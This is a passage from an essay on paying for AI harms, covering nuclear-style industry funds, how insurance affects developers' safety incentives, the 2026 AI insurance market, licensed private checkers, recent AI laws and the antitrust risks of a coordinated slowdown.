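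That question is very hard to answer, and a jury that answered it badly could ruin a company over a minor fault. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation will rarely be constitutional. A $45 billion charge for an accident that caused $100 million of harm would be 450 times the compensation.

### The nuclear model

Another approach makes the whole industry pay for a large accident. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 after private insurers refused to cover nuclear power at a price that utilities could afford. Each plant now carries about $500 million of its own insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of other plants contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The act caps the industry's liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide how to compensate any remaining victims. Congress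 has renewed the act repeatedly, and it now runs until 2065.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), whose 37 co-authors include researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, sketches a version of the Price-Anderson nuclear scheme for AI. According to Allen, the scheme would have about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. Suppose five developers split a $20 billion fund equally. If one caused a catastrophe, each of the other four would owe $4 billion, so they would all have good reason to watch one another. But if the law also capped liability, as Price-Anderson does, the developer at fault would owe at most $4.5 billion. Without the cap, a firm worth $100 billion could lose all of it. Copying the nuclear model exactly would therefore give the company with the most control over the risk less incentive to prevent a catastrophe.

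Allen also doubts the analogy because the United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, in known places and under one regulator, whereas businesses have built AI models into their operations in millions of places. This is a strong objection to using a nuclear-style fund for ordinary errors, such as thousands of companies receiving the same false advice. The objection is weaker for catastrophic risk, because only a few developers train the most capable models and a regulator could find them easily.

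The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio emphasises compulsory insurance, which the nuclear regime also includes. He expects insurers to examine developers closely before covering them.

### When insurance rewards care

Suppose a company runs a 1% risk each year of an accident that would do $10 billion of harm, and a safeguard costing $30 million a year would halve that risk. Leaving out the insurer's expenses and profit, the company's average yearly saving from the safeguard is:

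| Company's situation | Saving |
|---|---|
| Uninsured and able to pay $10 billion | $50 million |
| Uninsured and worth $1 billion | $5 million |
| Fully insured, and the insurer can check the safeguard | $50 million, through a lower premium |
| Fully insured, and the insurer can't check it | Nothing |

A judgment-proof company can't pay in full for an accident it causes. Compulsory insurance would lead it to buy safeguards if the insurer could check them. If the insurer couldn't, insurance would create moral hazard, because even a company rich enough to pay for the accident would lose its reason to be careful.

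Insurers therefore try to monitor their customers. They can inspect a company, require it to follow a safety standard, charge it less for good precautions, and refuse to pay if it behaved recklessly. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, adds that one insurer may cover a whole neighbourhood. The owner of a fire-resistant house may ignore the protection it gives the houses next door, but an insurer that covers them all saves money on every house. An insurer that covered every frontier developer would likewise gain from safety research that they could all use.

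An insurer that can't judge safeguards can still discourage risky growth by basing premiums on the size of the business, because a developer then pays more as it deploys its models more widely. However, this doesn't reward a developer for growing carefully.

A liability insurer wants to reduce what it pays, and doing so does not always reduce harm. After some cyberattacks, insurers' lawyers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked companies, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. The companies then learned less about how to prevent another attack. Trout suggests no-fault liability for AI catastrophes partly because there is no point in hiding evidence of negligence if negligence doesn't affect who pays.

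### Have insurers reduced losses elsewhere?

The most encouraging evidence comes from factories. American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers to their customers. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, according to Trout. Car insurers funded crash-test ratings and lobbied for airbags, and deaths per mile fell by 90% over the twentieth century. At US nuclear plants, serious safety incidents fell by more than 90%.

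These comparisons over time can't separate the effect of insurers from that of other changes. Machines and cars improved, governments passed safety laws, and nuclear operators had both a strict regulator and INPO's peer inspections. But the comparisons do show that losses can fall for decades under insurance, which would be surprising if moral hazard usually outweighed insurers' efforts to prevent losses.

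Nuclear insurers also judged risk well with little data. By the 1970s they expected about one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report at the time estimated one for every 20,000 years. The insurers' figure turned out to be the right order of magnitude. They had money at stake, which may have made them less willing to believe a reassuring calculation.

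Cyber insurance, the closest precedent for AI, has a much worse record. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance and cybersecurity, concluded in 2025 that it had largely failed to make companies more secure. Insurers competed on price and coverage, checked security superficially, and reimbursed ransoms that arguably financed more attacks. Trout replies that insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and insist on some basic protections, and their losses are under control. But an insurer can also control its losses by raising prices or covering less, so its profits are weak evidence that attacks do less damage.

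### The market for AI insurance in late 2026

Until recently, most business insurance covered AI by accident because the policies didn't mention it. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) reports an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents sits in conventional policies like these. Insurers collected no premium for that risk and set no safety conditions.

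Insurers are now removing cover for AI. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American policy wording introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), one excludes most injury and damage, another only harms such as defamation, and the third only harm from finished products and completed work. More than 60 insurers have filed to exclude AI, and state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests. Some wording is extremely broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose its cover over a false allegation that AI was involved. Not every insurer that files will use its exclusion, and AIG, for instance, has no current plans to do so.

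The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, says generative AI strains the usual tests of what private companies can insure because the largest possible losses are excessive, the average loss is high, and customers know much more about their risks than insurers do. The largest losses are a problem because one faulty model can hurt many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims, or $100 million, and will almost never see more than twenty. If they all use the same model and have losses only when it fails for everyone, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer needs about fifty times as much in reserve.

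*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that approves a factory's entire run of defective goods, where a human inspector might have missed one defective item.

Specialists are filling part of the gap. Armilla sells up to $25 million of cover per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells up to $50 million. Munich Re will pay if a model's error rate exceeds an agreed level. AIUC's founders include former employees of Anthropic and METR (Fortune, 2025). AIUC insures only companies that meet AIUC-1, its safety standard for AI agents, and outside evaluators test them every quarter. This is the clearest case so far of a business paying for safety measures to get insurance.

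Demand for AI insurance is uncertain. More than 90% of the 600 corporate insurance buyers in a Geneva Association survey said they needed cover for AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?* reports that demand hasn't caught up with the new products, because large losses haven't appeared. Businesses may say they want cover and then not pay for it, as some consumers do with privacy.

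The early losses also fall mostly outside the market that specialist insurers hope to serve. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that merely use AI rarely appear. Copyright owners have done well against developers because they can prove what they own and can sue as a group. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, which its insurance did not fully cover. People harmed by a model in less traceable ways have a much weaker case.

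Little insurance cover is available to frontier developers. OpenAI has as much as $300 million for emerging AI risks, although Semafor notes that sources dispute the figure. Anthropic told investors that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*), and warned that a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). A law requiring a developer to insure against $1 trillion of harm would therefore amount to a ban.

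A smaller requirement could still be useful. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer billions of dollars in cover by 2030 if the industry works together. If an insurer had a 1% chance each year of paying out $5 billion, halving that risk would save it $25 million a year on average. That would pay for a serious inspection team, even though $5 billion is only 0.5% of $1 trillion.

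Developers can avoid outside inspection by insuring themselves through a subsidiary called a captive. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered this. A captive helps a company plan for losses, but the company still bears them, so its incentives are about the same as if it were uninsured. Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that the developers own together, because no single member could control it.

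The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worry about insurance is exaggerated. In May 2026 they argued that existing policies were already paying some AI claims and that a dedicated market would develop, as one did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about product safety, but a market that took twenty years to mature would be little help against a catastrophe in the next five.

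### The CSIS proposals

Allen's paper, which CSIS published in September 2026, makes four proposals:

- The government should run a database of AI incidents, so that insurers can estimate how often things go wrong.
- Federal and state officials should review the new exclusions together before they become standard, and make insurers state clearly whether each policy covers AI.
- Congress should prepare a nuclear-style backstop, with public money available only after developers and insurers have paid.
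- Governments should license independent organisations to check AI systems against agreed standards.

Allen would start with the database, because the other proposals depend on its data. It would have a voluntary part, modelled on the system through which American pilots report near misses in return for some protection from punishment, and a compulsory part for severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. He says legislation could keep compulsory reports from people suing the company. That would encourage honest reporting, but it conflicts with Weil's proposal, since a court can't make a developer pay for a near miss disclosed only to the database.

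Allen mainly wants businesses to adopt AI faster, and he thinks good insurance would help. His sponsor, a nonprofit called Fathom, also devised the scheme for licensed checkers he recommends.

### Private regulators under public targets

Fathom's scheme resembles an older proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023). A government would set targets, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private companies to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy regulation from one of these companies, which would compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the targets. The government would revoke the licence of any company that missed them. Hadfield and Clark hoped this would attract people and investment that a government agency could not, and let rules change as fast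 as the technology.

One objection is that private regulators would compete on leniency, because developers are their customers. The proposal's answer is that a lenient regulator would miss its targets and lose its licence. This could work for frequent faults. If the AI systems of one regulator's clients gave dangerous medical advice twice as often as those of another's, the government could find out within months.

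It would not work for catastrophes. Suppose a strict regulator keeps its client's yearly risk of a catastrophe at 0.1%, while a lenient one allows 1%. After five years, the chance that neither client has had a catastrophe is

0.999⁵ × 0.99⁵ ≈ 95%

so the government would probably see two identical, perfect records. It would have to judge the regulators by their methods, for example by repeating some of their tests or planting faults for them to find. By then it would need much of the expertise that it had hoped to buy.

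Weil makes a similar objection to Fathom's licensed checkers, comparing them to the credit rating agencies before 2008. Allen replies that nobody supervised the agencies, whereas a state would license the checkers and forbid their staff to own shares in the companies they check. These rules would remove some conflicts of interest, but the developer would still choose its own checker.

### What legislatures have done

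Most of the AI laws that have passed make developers disclose more or submit to audits. Few change who pays for harm.

| Law or bill | Status | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | Would have set rules for compensating victims |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Revised in 2024 | Treats software and AI as products |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Would have clarified developers' liability for some catastrophes |
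| California's frontier AI transparency law | Passed in 2025 | Disclosure of safeguards; protection for whistleblowers |
| New York and Illinois frontier AI laws | Passed | Third-party audits; in Illinois, reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-100 | Passed in June 2026 | Voluntary trial of up to five licensed checkers from July 2027 |
| Ohio's House Bill 628 | In committee in August 2026 | Licensed checkers; strong protection from lawsuits for systems that pass |
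| California's SB 813 | Undecided in early September 2026 | Licensed certifiers; protection from liability |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Compulsory checks of large frontier developers |

The Ohio bill would reward developers whose systems pass a check by lowering their liability. A victim could then win a lawsuit only with clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as deceiving the checker. This would be good for the public if the checks are strict, but lenient checks would protect developers from lawsuits in return for very little, and developers would pay for less of the harm they cause. Connecticut's version is milder, because passing a check would only count as evidence in a developer's favour.

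The federal draft would instead require large developers to hire a licensed checker within a year and again every six months, and to give it access to unredacted records. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation. One such fine would equal about 0.5% of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so a developer might pay it and carry on, as the Haifa parents did. The draft would also override state laws on AI model development for three years, which could affect the New York and Illinois audits.

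### Antitrust and joint slowdowns

Liability and insurance leave each developer to decide how fast to develop AI. The race models suggest that developers may also need to slow down together, and competition law makes that risky. US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less is one of the clearest violations. Customers who sue successfully can recover three times their losses.

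Good intentions are a poor defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court reviewed a professional rule that stopped American engineers from competing on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether they were right, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception. If AI developers agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous, their defence would be much the same.

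Subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. They claim that the company leaders' public support for slowing down AI amounts to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

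The subscribers have to prove there was an agreement. Companies may lawfully watch one another and each decide to slow down, which is roughly how pacing works in Fudenberg and Koh's model. They may also jointly ask for a law that would slow them all. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have since renewed their calls for lawmakers and the industry to rein in AI (Eastland, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs Call for Reining in Advanced AI Systems*). But a company's public statement that it would slow down if its rivals did could look like an invitation to agree. Even a weak lawsuit may therefore discourage developers from discussing the details a workable slowdown would need, such as what counts as a more powerful model.

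Exempting AI developers from antitrust law has dangers, because companies allowed to discuss speed could also discuss prices, and a common limit would protect today's leaders from competition. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell developers that they may share test results and security warnings, since sharing these doesn't restrict anyone's output. They could not safely promise that developers may agree on a speed, because private customers could still sue. A law that set the limit would avoid this problem, because developers would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

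An insurer jointly owned by AI developers might partly get around antitrust law. Trout points out that the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 shields insurance from much of federal antitrust law, though it doesn't permit boycotts. The insurer could charge a developer more for training a more dangerous model or skipping safety tests, which would make speed expensive without developers agreeing to limit it. Nobody has tried this with AI. If members set premiums mainly to hold back a faster rival, a court might well decide they were running a cartel.
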